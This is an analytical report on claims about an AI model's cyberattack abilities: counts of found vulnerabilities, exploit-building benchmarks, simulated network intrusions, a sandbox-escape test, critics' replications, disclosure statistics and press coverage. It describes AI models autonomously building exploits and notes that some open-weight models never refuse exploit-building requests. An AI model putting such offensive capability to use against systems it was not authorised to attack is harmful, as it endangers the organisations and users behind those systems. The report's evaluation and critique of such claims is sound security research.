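The draft is weak evidence of what Anthropic as a whole believed. Anthropic called the files early drafts, and The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) described two versions, apparently from the leak, that differed only in the model's name. Anthropic's announcement of 7 April does not include the more alarming prediction about outpacing defenders, which had by then been public for twelve days. Anthropic wrote instead that there was "reason for optimism".

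### What "thousands" meant

On 7 April Anthropic published three documents about the model: a short announcement of Project Glasswing, a technical report by its red team, and a system card. The red team is the staff who test what harm a model could do, and a system card is a developer's description of a model's tests and risks.

The number most people remember from the announcement is "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities", but the announcement did not mention how many of them a person had checked. The technical report, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), put the number checked at 198. Human contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of those reports and came within one level of it in 98%. The team reasoned that if the rest held up equally well, it would have more than a thousand further critical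 flaws and thousands more of high severity, but acknowledged that it could not be certain of those ratings.

So the headline figure was an extrapolation, and people had reviewed at most about a tenth of the reports it covered. Anthropic sent the reports that looked most severe to human reviewers first, so the 198 they reviewed may not resemble the rest. A random sample of that size would have been enough, with a margin of error on the 89% of about four percentage points either way. Agreement about how serious a flaw is also doesn't show that someone could use it in an attack.

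There were still good reasons to believe that most of the flaws were real. The team concentrated on memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't, and a standard tool detects these almost perfectly. Anthropic had earlier sent Mozilla 112 bugs that its previous model found in the Firefox browser, and all of them were genuine. The tool can't confirm logic flaws, such as a login page that lets in someone without a password, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that they had no comparable check for those.

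Vendors had fully patched fewer than 1% of what the technical report calls "potential vulnerabilities". The word "potential" does not appear in the announcement's sentence about thousands of vulnerabilities.

Only one of the announcement's three examples, a chain of Linux flaws, gave an attacker control of a machine. The OpenBSD flaw only let an attacker crash a machine. The third example was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that handles video. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the flaw. Carlini and colleagues did not rate it critical and thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

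In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in May that Anthropic's testers had been most concerned about the model's ability to turn flaws into exploits and join them into complete attacks, not about the number of flaws it found. A headline about that ability would have been more informative.

### How the model worked, and against what

Anthropic wrote in the announcement that the model had found nearly all the flaws described there, and built many of the exploits, "entirely autonomously, without any human steering". Carlini and colleagues wrote that they put a program and its source code on an isolated computer and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. Many copies of the model then worked at the same time on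 different files, starting with the most promising. A final copy reviewed each report and judged whether the bug was real and interesting.

A thousand such runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warned that this figure only makes sense in hindsight, because nobody knows in advance which run will succeed.

The best public evidence of autonomy comes from FreeBSD, another operating system. The model found a 17-year-old flaw in the system's file-sharing service that let anyone on the internet take full control of an affected server. It wrote a working exploit with no human help after the initial request. A separate security company had shown that Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous model, could exploit the same flaw, but only with an expert's guidance.

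The browser attacks involved more human work. Carlini and colleagues reported that the model found the flaws and built the first stage of the exploits on its own, and that they "then worked with" it to make the attacks more serious. One result was a web page that could give an attacker access to the core of a visitor's operating system. That is much more alarming than a crash, but the team published none of the details because vendors had not fixed the flaws.

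Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) and the technical report describe the conditions of the other main tests, which the announcement mostly leaves out:

| Test | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting Firefox flaws | 181 working exploits, against 2 in several hundred tries for Opus 4.6 | Bugs supplied and already fixed; browser's main protections absent |
| Exploiting known Linux flaws | Exploits for more than half of the 40 flaws the model picked from a list of 100 | Flaws already public; the two published exploits need a permission that most hardened machines disable |
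| Attacking about 7,000 entry points in open-source software | Full control of 10 fully patched programs | One attempt at each entry point |
| CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws | 83%, against 67% for Opus 4.6 | Description of each flaw supplied |
| Simulated company network | Completed an attack that would take an expert over 10 hours | No active defences; little monitoring |
| Simulated industrial control network | Not completed | Limit on how much text the model could process |
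| Escaping a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment | No new exploit found | Correct settings and current patches |

According to the system card, almost all of the new model's successful runs against Firefox relied on the same two bugs, so the 181 exploits were not 181 separate ways into the browser. When Anthropic removed those two bugs and repeated the test, the new model still did better than its predecessors. Across the tests it used four different bugs, while Opus 4.6 used one, unreliably. That is a large improvement, but the ratio of 181 exploits to 2 makes it look larger than it was.

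Carlini and colleagues also wrote that all the exploits they discussed worked on "the fully hardened system, with all defenses enabled". That cannot be true of the Firefox test, which a footnote says ran without the browser's sandbox, or of the Linux exploits that needed a special permission. The sentence appears in a part of the report about newly discovered flaws, so the team may have meant only the exploits for those flaws. Readers who quoted it alone would have been wrong about some of the most cited results.

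In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic concluded that the model could attack "at least small-scale enterprise networks with weak security posture" on its own. Anthropic treated the scores as a minimum because results were still improving when the model reached its processing limit. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AI models were already improving rapidly at hacking tasks before Mythos Preview appeared.

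### Who gains in the end

Anthropic's forecast in April was more hopeful than the leaked draft. Carlini and colleagues expect powerful models to help defenders more than attackers, but only once the security world has adjusted. They base this on the history of fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. At first, people feared that fuzzers would help attackers, and to some extent they did, but fuzzing is now a routine part of defence.

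They were less confident about the near future, saying that attackers could gain the advantage if AI companies release such models carelessly and that the transition "may be tumultuous regardless". They gave no dates for the start or end of this period, so either a few bad months or years of successful attacks could fit the forecast, which makes it hard to test.

The technical report also shows a weakness in the comparison with fuzzers. Finding bugs helps defenders only if someone fixes them, and vendors had fixed fewer than 1% of the bugs the model reported. The announcement offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. The donations could pay maintainers to write fixes, but most of the money would pay for finding more flaws.

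In the announcement, the company also tied the remedy to national policy, arguing that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead in AI technology". The vulnerability findings don't show whether this is right, because a foreign model that found the same bugs could help defenders in the same way.

The technical report gave organisations without access to the model more practical advice than the announcement did. It suggested that they install updates faster, turn on automatic updates and use models already on sale to look for flaws. The announcement, which far more people read, mostly described what selected partners would do.

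### What outsiders could not check

Anthropic had a sound reason for withholding details of unpatched flaws. Even a patch gives attackers clues, because they can compare the old code with the new. In the Linux test, Mythos Preview built exploits from little more than a flaw's public number and a reference to the code change that fixed it. Carlini and colleagues therefore chose bugs that had been fixed for over a year for the two Linux exploits they explained in detail. They also explained the FreeBSD exploit step by step, although that flaw was newly found and its fix was much more recent.

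For many of the unpatched flaws, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes and promised to replace each with the full document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the vendor. Contractors checked each flaw before Anthropic reported it, so any flaw still waiting for a check in April had no deadline yet. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that a hash proves a file existed on a certain date, but that the file could be empty.

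In April, outsiders could therefore examine the fixed flaws in OpenBSD, FFmpeg, FreeBSD and Linux, and reproduce the published exploits. They could not count the flaws, tell how many were duplicates, measure how often the model was wrong, or find out whether an older model would have found the same ones. Anthropic's choice of examples may make the model look weaker or stronger than it is. Carlini and colleagues called the new exploits they could discuss the simplest ones, which would mean the public evidence understates the model's ability. But they chose the two Linux walkthroughs as the best demonstrations of that ability. They also reported that the model had referred to published instructions in a few tests on old flaws, so some of its success there may have come from memory.

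In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic stated that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous models, did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview. The card's summary of risk under that policy concludes that "catastrophic risks remain low", but it covers only chemical and biological weapons, models acting against their makers' wishes, and automated research, not hacking. Anthropic explained its decision by the capabilities it had found and did not cite a published threshold that the model had crossed, so outsiders have no rule for predicting whether the company will withhold the next model.

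### The open letter and the "Critical" rating

In the open letter of 27 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other signatories warned that AI-driven attacks would spread widely in the coming months. Anthropic had already written in April that "it will not be long" before others had models like Mythos Preview, so the letter mainly added a shorter and somewhat clearer timeframe. The letter did not announce a model or describe an unpatched flaw, so the usual reason for withholding evidence hardly applies. The signatories could have supported their forecast with figures on how quickly attackers were adopting these tools.

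The letter's remedies suited ordinary organisations better than Project Glasswing had, since any owner of an old system can put barriers around it without an AI company's permission. That makes an error in the forecast less harmful, though no less likely. Much of the work would also protect against attackers who don't use AI.

Five days later OpenAI confirmed that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical". Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI had published its definition of the threshold in advance, so readers could compare the evidence with it. That evidence came from OpenAI's own benchmarks and from experts. The definition requires more than exploits for known flaws, so Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench supports only part of the rating.

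OpenAI rated Astra critically dangerous but also offered reassurance about its safeguards. The two claims are consistent, even though OpenAI sells the model, because the rating describes what Astra can do for users with the fullest access and the reassurance describes the version most customers get. Outsiders can check the reassurance more easily than the rating, because any customer can try to get past the safeguards and publish what happens, but repeating the tests behind the rating requires special access.

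## What did the announced capabilities mean for defenders?

After Anthropic's announcement in April 2026, defenders needed to know whether Claude Mythos Preview would make break-ins more likely, and whether anyone would fix the flaws it found before attackers used them. Government testers partly answered these questions within a week. The rest of the answer became clear only after months of public records showed what the companies in Project Glasswing did with the model.

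### A network with nobody guarding it

The British AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos Preview two kinds of test. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model has to break into a small target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI grades these puzzles by the experience a person would need. On the expert ones, which no model could solve before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. There are not many such puzzles, though. The version of the suite that AISI uses to compare old and new models has 70 tasks, only eight of them at expert level, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

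Each puzzle tests one skill, but a real attack needs many in the right order, so AISI also used a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps per attempt. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

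The range was easier to attack than a real company's network. The model started inside the network, so it didn't have to break in, and the designers had built in a route to full control, which a real network may not have. The range also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas a competent security team might cut off a noisy intruder long before step 32. AISI reached much the same limited conclusion as Anthropic's system card, that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but added the condition that it already had access to them.

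With only ten attempts, chance can also affect the result a lot. For 3 successes out of 10, the exact 95% confidence interval, meaning the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well, is about 7% to 65%. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the same range in 6 of 10 attempts, which gives an interval of about 26% to 88%. The two intervals overlap widely, so these figures can't show that the newer version was better. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, their results would still differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons.

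A better sign of improvement is that the newer version also finished AISI's second range, a simulated industrial site called Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

At the test's 7% success rate, an attacker who could try ten times without being noticed would get in about half the time. That rate is little reassurance to a company with nobody watching for attacks, but it also gives little reason for alarm to one that would notice the first failed attempt.

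AISI also estimates the length of the longest tasks a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert needs. In February 2026 it calculated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of 8 months in November 2025. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI couldn't measure how much better, because Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in the test suite on every attempt, and the suite had no harder ones.

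### How far ahead was Mythos Preview?

GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released to the public in April, finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, matching Mythos Preview's original result. On this test, Anthropic's restricted model was barely ahead of one that anyone could buy, although the public version of GPT-5.5 had safeguards against dangerous uses.

The gap was much larger in building exploits. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, ran several models on ExploitBench. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed this test from 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages. Each model receives a flawed copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The score is the share of 16 possible milestones, from triggering a crash to running any code the attacker likes, that the model reaches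 across all the flaws.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives scores for ExploitBench and for CTF-Archive, a set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag puzzles. GLM-5.2 is a Chinese open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers.

| Test | What the model starts with | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Access to an unguarded network | 3 of 10 runs finished; newer version 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | Reached step 11 of 32 on average |
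| CTF-Archive | A puzzle with a hidden text | 65.6% | 70.5% | 39.3% |
| ExploitBench | A known flaw and its patch | 57.2% | 40.7% | 21.4% |

The gap on ExploitBench is far too large to be chance, since the standard errors are about one point. On the puzzles, the standard errors are nearly three points, so GPT-5.5's small lead could easily be chance. CAISI switched off the outer safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, so customers would get less help than these scores suggest.

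The size of the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 depends on the measure, so people could cite real results to support either alarm or reassurance. Mythos Preview's ExploitBench score was about 40% higher than GPT-5.5's. But it gained complete control of the browser engine with 16 to 18 of the 41 flaws, compared with one or two for GPT-5.5, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a former bug bounty hunter. On a broader academic test of 898 flaws that Mosk cites, Mythos Preview built working exploits for 157 and GPT-5.5 for 120.

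ExploitBench puts a model in roughly the position of an attacker on the day a vendor publishes a patch, before many users have installed it. A high score is therefore a reason for defenders to install patches faster. It does not show whether the model can find previously unknown flaws, which was the claim that made headlines.

### Recognising a flaw and finding one

The best-known challenge to that claim came from Stanislav Fort of AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave small, cheap models code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased. All eight recognised the FreeBSD flaw that let a stranger take over a server. One of them cost 11 cents per million tokens, the fragments of text that companies use to price AI use. Only one of the eight fully explained the subtler OpenBSD flaw, and another came close.

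Fort concluded that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model". He used "system" to mean everything around the model: the software that chooses which code to examine, the checks on the model's reports, and the people who know how to work with maintainers. He thought many cheap models searching everywhere could find more vulnerabilities than one expensive model limited to places chosen by guesswork.

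Fort gave the models the relevant function and explained what it did, rather than having them search all the code. For the OpenBSD flaw, he also prompted them to consider the numerical overflow behind it. He acknowledged that the results did not show that small models could find and exploit such flaws on their own.

After Fort published, a reader named Chase Brower pointed out that one of the small models still reported a flaw in the FreeBSD code when given the corrected version. Fort then tested six models on the corrected code, three times each. Five of them raised at least one false alarm, and 12 of the 18 answers were wrong. A model that flags both versions gives its user little help in telling vulnerable code from fixed code.

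False alarms matter much more in a search than in a test of one function. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and one of them contains a serious flaw. A model that always recognises the flaw, but also wrongly flags one sound function in ten, would produce about 1,000 false reports along with the real one, and somebody would have to check them all. Small models might do better on ordinary code than on Fort's corrected function, which looks almost identical to the broken one, but too many false reports can still make a search fail. Fort notes that a flood of worthless reports ended the bug bounty programme of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data.

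The security company Semgrep ran a test closer to Anthropic's. According to the essay on Mythos's capabilities, it gave models including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 tools and the files that contained the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws, then asked them to find vulnerabilities. None found either flaw in repeated trials, and most still failed when the researchers pointed them to the right function. This suggests that Fort's results depended heavily on the prompts. However, Semgrep sells code-scanning products, and a different set-up might have got better results from the same models.

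AISLE then built a simple scanning program that uses small models. *System Over Model* reports that the program detected the FreeBSD flaw in repeated tests and found new FreeBSD bugs that the maintainers confirmed. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar reported that one such rediscovery cost under $100. AISLE also claimed credit for three official FreeBSD security advisories in the same release cycle in which Anthropic received credit for three.

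This is more persuasive than the original experiment, because a confirmed new flaw can't come from a hint in the prompt. It shows that defenders could start finding serious flaws with AI without Anthropic's permission, but not that the two systems were equally good. Three advisories each, from searches of unknown size, aren't enough to determine how much either system missed. AISLE reported only unconfirmed candidates in OpenBSD, where Anthropic had found the more difficult flaw.

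The small models in Fort's tests also could not build the exploit. The FreeBSD flaw let an attacker send only about 304 bytes of harmful data at a time, and Mythos Preview's attack needed more than 1,000, so Mythos Preview split it across 15 requests. When Fort described the size limit to the small models, none suggested this. Several proposed other ways around the limit, but he did not test whether they worked.

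The day after the announcement, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, wrote, "To a certain degree, I feel that we were played." In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, he objected that Anthropic had tested the model with an important protection switched off, that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that the model was only incrementally better than its recent predecessors.

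Marcus was right that the Firefox test ran without the browser's sandbox, but the FreeBSD exploit didn't depend on that shortcut. The open-weight objection applies to recognising flaws in code that someone has already isolated, and Marcus acknowledged that the comparison used "a simplified preparation". His claim about incremental progress, made before AISI's results, has held up for general hacking puzzles but not for exploit building. His conclusion was milder than his title. He thought the demonstration proved that governments and companies had work to do, but did not show an immediate threat. AISI's results don't contradict that, because its test networks were unguarded.

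Reassuring claims lost their qualifications as easily as frightening ones did. The Decoder covered Fort's results under a headline that began *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, implying that the whole claim had collapsed. In June, after the release of GLM-5.2, SecureWorld's *Alert* announced that the Chinese model had "just matched Mythos on bug-finding", but the independent test it described had compared GLM-5.2 with Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary coding tool, on a single type of flaw.

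### 271 flaws in Firefox, one in curl

Maintainers who used Mythos Preview on their own software got very different results. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, expected a long list of problems and got one low-severity vulnerability. Other AI tools had already found a dozen or more in curl, though he conceded that those may have been easier to find. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, more than in the previous 15 months combined. It credited 271 of the 423 to Mythos Preview. Both cases come from the essay on Mythos's capabilities, which reasonably treats curl as a poor place to look for new flaws because people and tools have examined it constantly and it does far less than a browser.

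The Firefox count of 271 flaws deserves more weight than Anthropic's "thousands", because engineers at the affected organisation had examined and fixed these flaws. The count doesn't mean there were 271 ways to take over a computer running Firefox, or show how many of the flaws an attacker could have combined into a working attack.

It also doesn't show how many of the flaws only Mythos Preview could have found. Its predecessor had already sent Mozilla 112 genuine bugs. Comparing 112 with 271 could mislead in either direction, because the earlier search had removed some of the easier flaws and nobody has published how much effort went into each. XBOW, a company that tests hacking models, offers some independent support for a real difference. It found Mythos Preview substantially better than earlier models at spotting possible flaws in source code, and better than GPT-5.5 when both had only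 the code to work from. It also thought the cheaper GPT-5.5 was probably the better choice for most jobs.

The episode was almost entirely good news for Firefox users, because browsers install most updates automatically. With other software, developers might have taken much longer to fix the flaws, or users might have taken much longer to install the fixes.

### What the public records show

Mosk's working paper of November 2026 is the most thorough attempt to measure the effect on defenders. He counted publicly disclosed vulnerabilities at 13 Project Glasswing firms: the 12 launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. He then needed a comparison group of similar firms without the model.

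Mosk's main comparison group was 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and several router makers. Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models in September 2025, so none could join Project Glasswing. Mosk measured how disclosures changed in each group between October 2025 and September 2026 and attributed the difference to access. This is valid if disclosures in both groups would have grown in the same proportion without the project.

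Disclosures by the firms with access rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 extra flaws per firm each month on top of about 29. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose more, to about two and a half times their earlier level. Disclosures of flaws that no automatic check can confirm, such as a missing permission check, rose about as much as those of flaws that testing tools can verify. This is useful evidence because Anthropic's own team had concentrated on memory errors and had no comparable check for other kinds of flaw.

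To test the result, Mosk repeated the analysis as if the launch had happened in April 2025 and found no effect. Leaving out one firm at a time changed the estimate only a little. He also found no sign that China had tightened its disclosure rules after April 2026, a change that would have made the firms with access look more productive than they were.

Other checks make the effect look smaller. Disclosures rose by about 40% relative to those of 26 large firms outside China, such as Oracle, Intel and Adobe. Mosk had to end that comparison in May, before most of the growth, because some of these firms may have gained access when Anthropic added about 150 organisations on 2 June. Some may also have been among the 40 or so unnamed organisations that had access from the start, which would hide part of the effect.

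The Chinese firms couldn't use Mythos Preview or Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released to its ordinary customers in February. When Mosk allowed for a separate jump starting in February, the additional rise after the launch of Project Glasswing fell from about 120% to about 63%. This calculation somewhat understates the effect of Mythos Preview, because the launch partners were already using it in March. But it suggests that Opus 4.6, a public model, contributed to the rise.

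Data on who found the flaws support the same conclusion. Flaws found by the firms' own security teams rose from about 4 a month per firm to 32, which is hard to explain without a powerful new tool. But flaws reported by outsiders rose more in absolute terms, from about 18 to 54, and most of the outsiders had no access to Mythos Preview. Mosk found that the extra outside reports came mainly from people and teams with no credited finds in 2024. Some may have worked for other companies in the programme, but others were probably using AI tools that anyone could buy.

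The records support Anthropic's claim that the model helped selected defenders find many more serious flaws, but not the stronger claim that the whole surge of 2026 came from one restricted model.

### Why a smaller share of exploited flaws is not fewer attacks

Mosk checked two catalogues of known exploited flaws to see whether the extra disclosures had helped attackers. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms.

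The share of published flaws that attackers exploit can fall without any fall in attacks. Suppose a group of firms publishes 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14 of them, or 1.4%. If AI triples the number of published flaws to 3,000 and attackers carry on exactly as before, still exploiting 14, the share falls to about 0.47%. That is a drop of two thirds, or 0.9 percentage points.

Mosk reaches the same explanation, which he calls dilution. The number of exploited flaws did not change relative to the large non-Chinese firms. The Glasswing firms together published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch. He calls the fall in the share "suggestive rather than established", partly because only 13 firms had access. In his main window, attackers exploited only eight Chinese flaws within three months, so the comparison rests on very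 few cases.

The most important fall was in the share of disclosed flaws that were zero-days, meaning they were already under attack when they became public. But the number of zero-days did not fall, as it should have if Mythos Preview had let defenders reach these flaws first. Mosk points out that the share falls almost automatically when companies scan more code, because scans usually find flaws that nobody was using, while vendors often learn of zero-days from attacks. He also notes that attackers had probably prepared most of the zero-days of mid-2026 before April, and that the Glasswing firms see only about four a month, so any benefit might take longer than six months to show.

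Mosk wrote in the paper's abstract that frontier AI helped defenders find and fix more flaws "before attackers exploited them". That is literally true of the extra flaws, since there is no evidence that attackers exploited them. But a hurried reader could think the model had prevented attacks, which Mosk later says he has not shown.

The results are also mildly reassuring about the danger of disclosure. The extra flaws looked as exploitable as earlier ones on a standard scoring system, and Mosk found that published exploit code rose roughly in line with disclosures when comparing the Glasswing firms with the large non-Chinese ones. Real attacks did not rise with them, although the data can rule out only a doubling of attacks, not a moderate rise or fall. One explanation is that attackers have limited time and choose the most profitable flaws.

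### From a report to an installed patch

Mosk found that the Glasswing firms took no longer to fix flaws than before, though people had good reason to fear that vendors could not fix flaws as fast as AI found them. He used flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, which records when it tells a vendor about a flaw and when the vendor ships a fix. His estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, the organisations that package Linux for users, still passed on half of the fixes within a day.

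However, Mosk could measure only flaws that had been made public. Anthropic reported in May that its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within a month, most of them still undisclosed. Mosk estimates an increase of about 470 disclosures a month across the 13 firms, and at that rate 10,000 flaws would take almost two years to disclose. The comparison is rough, since the 10,000 include flaws from other organisations and companies don't always publish flaws in systems that only they run. Still, fast repair of the disclosed flaws is weak evidence of how quickly the undisclosed ones are being fixed.

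The queue is itself a risk because each entry describes a weakness that someone has already found. Anyone who stole the list would not need a model to find those weaknesses.

Mosk's data don't cover the last step, installing the patch, but he cites research on medium-sized and large American organisations to argue that many users are slow to do it. For these users, a large number of newly published fixes means more work, and until they install them they may be worse off than when the flaws were secret. After testing Mythos Preview, the AI Security Institute recommended installing updates regularly, controlling who can log in, and keeping records of network activity, none of which requires a frontier model.

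### Who had to do without

All twelve launch partners were headquartered in the United States. Their products are used everywhere, so a fix at Microsoft or Apple also protects users in Kenya or China. Organisations that write their own software or maintain products the partners didn't examine lost out directly, as did vendors that Anthropic excluded altogether. Chinese and Russian firms were barred at every stage. Chinese firms could use Chinese models, but those were weaker.

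Excluding a vendor also leaves its customers exposed, wherever they live. Many of the exploited Chinese flaws in Mosk's data are in home routers and cameras, which criminals take over in large numbers and use to attack others. Public evidence that attackers are using such a flaw first appears a median of 175 days after the flaw is published, compared with the same day for flaws in the Glasswing firms' products.

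Independent researchers who live on bug bounties lost some of their advantage when some of the companies that pay them got a much better tool. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers and teams. Those who had previously worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than researchers with no such history, and about two and a half times as many in code from other vendors outside China. They did not leave the market, and their shift to other vendors may have spread some of the benefit to software that Mythos Preview had not examined. Mosk warns that part of the decline at the Glasswing firms could have begun before the launch, and the decline amounted to only about one fewer flaw every two years for a typical researcher who specialised in those firms.

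### What would favour attackers

Restricted release gives defenders an advantage only until attackers have something similar. AISI found that the best open-weight models it tested in 2026 performed about as well on hacking tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the four-to-seven-month gap held for Mythos Preview, a downloadable equivalent would appear between August and November 2026. AISI warns against this kind of prediction because the open models it tested had matched older closed models, and Mythos Preview was a large jump in capability.

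A test in July showed that the gap was closing quickly but had not closed. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a Chinese model that its maker, Moonshot AI, planned to release for anyone to download. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, three months after AISI first reported a model finishing it. It scored 32% on ExploitBench and achieved full control on none of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20. So Kimi K3 would have helped an attacker move through a badly defended network, but would have been much less help in turning a new patch into an attack.

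Once people can download a model, its maker can no longer withdraw it or monitor and ban its users. Users can also remove much of its training to refuse harmful requests, although they would have little need to with GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to help build exploits, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the tests.

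The models' scores on AISI's ranges kept rising as they were allowed more tokens. The writer Drew Breunig concluded, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that defenders must now spend more on searching for flaws than attackers spend on exploiting them. This goes further than AISI's evidence, which came from attacks on a network with planted weaknesses. Curl's experience suggests that searches of well-maintained code can soon stop finding much. Defenders also need to fix a flaw only once, while every attacker has to find it again. But low prices do help attackers who are willing to use a weaker model many times. AISI estimated that one full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro.

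Cheap attack attempts are most useful against organisations that install patches late and don't watch their networks. These conditions are also the closest to those in AISI's cyber ranges. A well-run bank can respond to stronger attacking models by patching faster and using similar models itself. A small clinic with an old server may have nobody to do either, and it could face more attacks even if the largest software companies find the flaws before attackers do.

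## How did the press report Claude Mythos Preview?

Claude Mythos Preview was in the news twelve days before Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026. The most alarming articles appeared in the week after the announcement. Sceptical articles appeared that week too, at first mostly in newsletters and on technology sites. In May, CNBC and Reuters published pieces questioning the alarm.

### A belief becomes a fact

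Beatrice Nolan's leak story for Fortune on 26 March relied on files that the researchers Roy Paz of the security company LayerX and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge had found in Anthropic's unprotected data store. Nolan asked Pauwels to assess the material and told Anthropic about the leak. The company then closed the store to the public and confirmed that it was testing a new model. Nolan could therefore establish that the leaked draft was genuine, but she could not verify its description of the model's dangers because only Anthropic and a few early customers could use the model.

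In that story, Nolan wrote that the company "believes" the model poses unprecedented cybersecurity risks. On 31 March, in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, Nolan mentioned the draft again, this time saying it described a model that "presents" such risks. The change is small, and it came in a background sentence, where reporters have little room for caveats. But Anthropic had not yet published any test results, so the claim had become firmer without new evidence.

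### The first headlines

The New York Times headlined its news report *Anthropic Claims Its New A.I. Model, Mythos, Is a Cybersecurity ‘Reckoning’* (2026). The word "Claims" and the quotation marks around "Reckoning" showed that the judgement was Anthropic's. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, also attributed its headline to the company, but used the phrase "too powerful to release", which does not appear in the announcement. The phrase sounds more permanent than what Anthropic wrote. The company did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it hoped to offer models of the same class "at scale" once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous output.

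Newton Cheng, the cyber lead of Anthropic's red team, declined in an interview with The Verge to give details of the model's successes beyond the published examples, according to a copy of the article in TechYes' *Anthropic project glasswing cybersecurity* (2026).

### Thomas Friedman's column

By 8 April Thomas Friedman, the New York Times' foreign affairs columnist, had interrupted his writing about the war with Iran to warn readers about the model. Partway through the column he quoted Anthropic almost word for word, including the careful phrase "including some in every major operating system and web browser". But before and after the quotation, he widened the claim in his own words:

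- If criminals got the model, they could hack "pretty much every major software system in the world".
- The affected operating systems and browsers run power grids, waterworks, hospitals and military systems.
- If the model became widely available, every criminal, terrorist organisation and country would be able to hack "any major infrastructure system".
- Children might take down the power grid after school, an example that Friedman insisted was not hyperbole.

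To switch off the power, an attacker who finds a flaw in an operating system that a power company uses still has to reach the right machines, build a working exploit for them, and avoid being caught. Each of these steps needs its own evidence. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete a simulated industrial network, the test closest to Friedman's example. The AI Security Institute did not report until May that a newer version could sometimes finish a different one. Friedman's example therefore went well beyond the evidence when he wrote it and somewhat less far beyond it a month later, though neither simulation was a real power grid.

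Friedman had better support for his point about unskilled attackers. Carlini and colleagues had written that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find flaws that would let them run code on other people's machines. The engineers left it running overnight and had a complete working exploit in the morning. These were engineers at the company that built the model, so their result doesn't show that children could cause a blackout by accident. But it suggests that an attacker would need less training than before.

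The sources for Friedman's column were Anthropic's statement, unnamed "technologists involved", and one named person, Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft research executive whom Friedman calls his technology tutor. Friedman wrote that the announcement was "not a publicity stunt" and gave as evidence that technology companies had been talking privately with the Trump administration. Those talks show that the companies took the matter seriously enough to brief officials, but a company might do that even if its claims were exaggerated. He did not name anyone who had tested the model or quote anyone who doubted the claims. He also left out that people had checked only 198 of the reported flaws, a number Anthropic had published on the day of the announcement.

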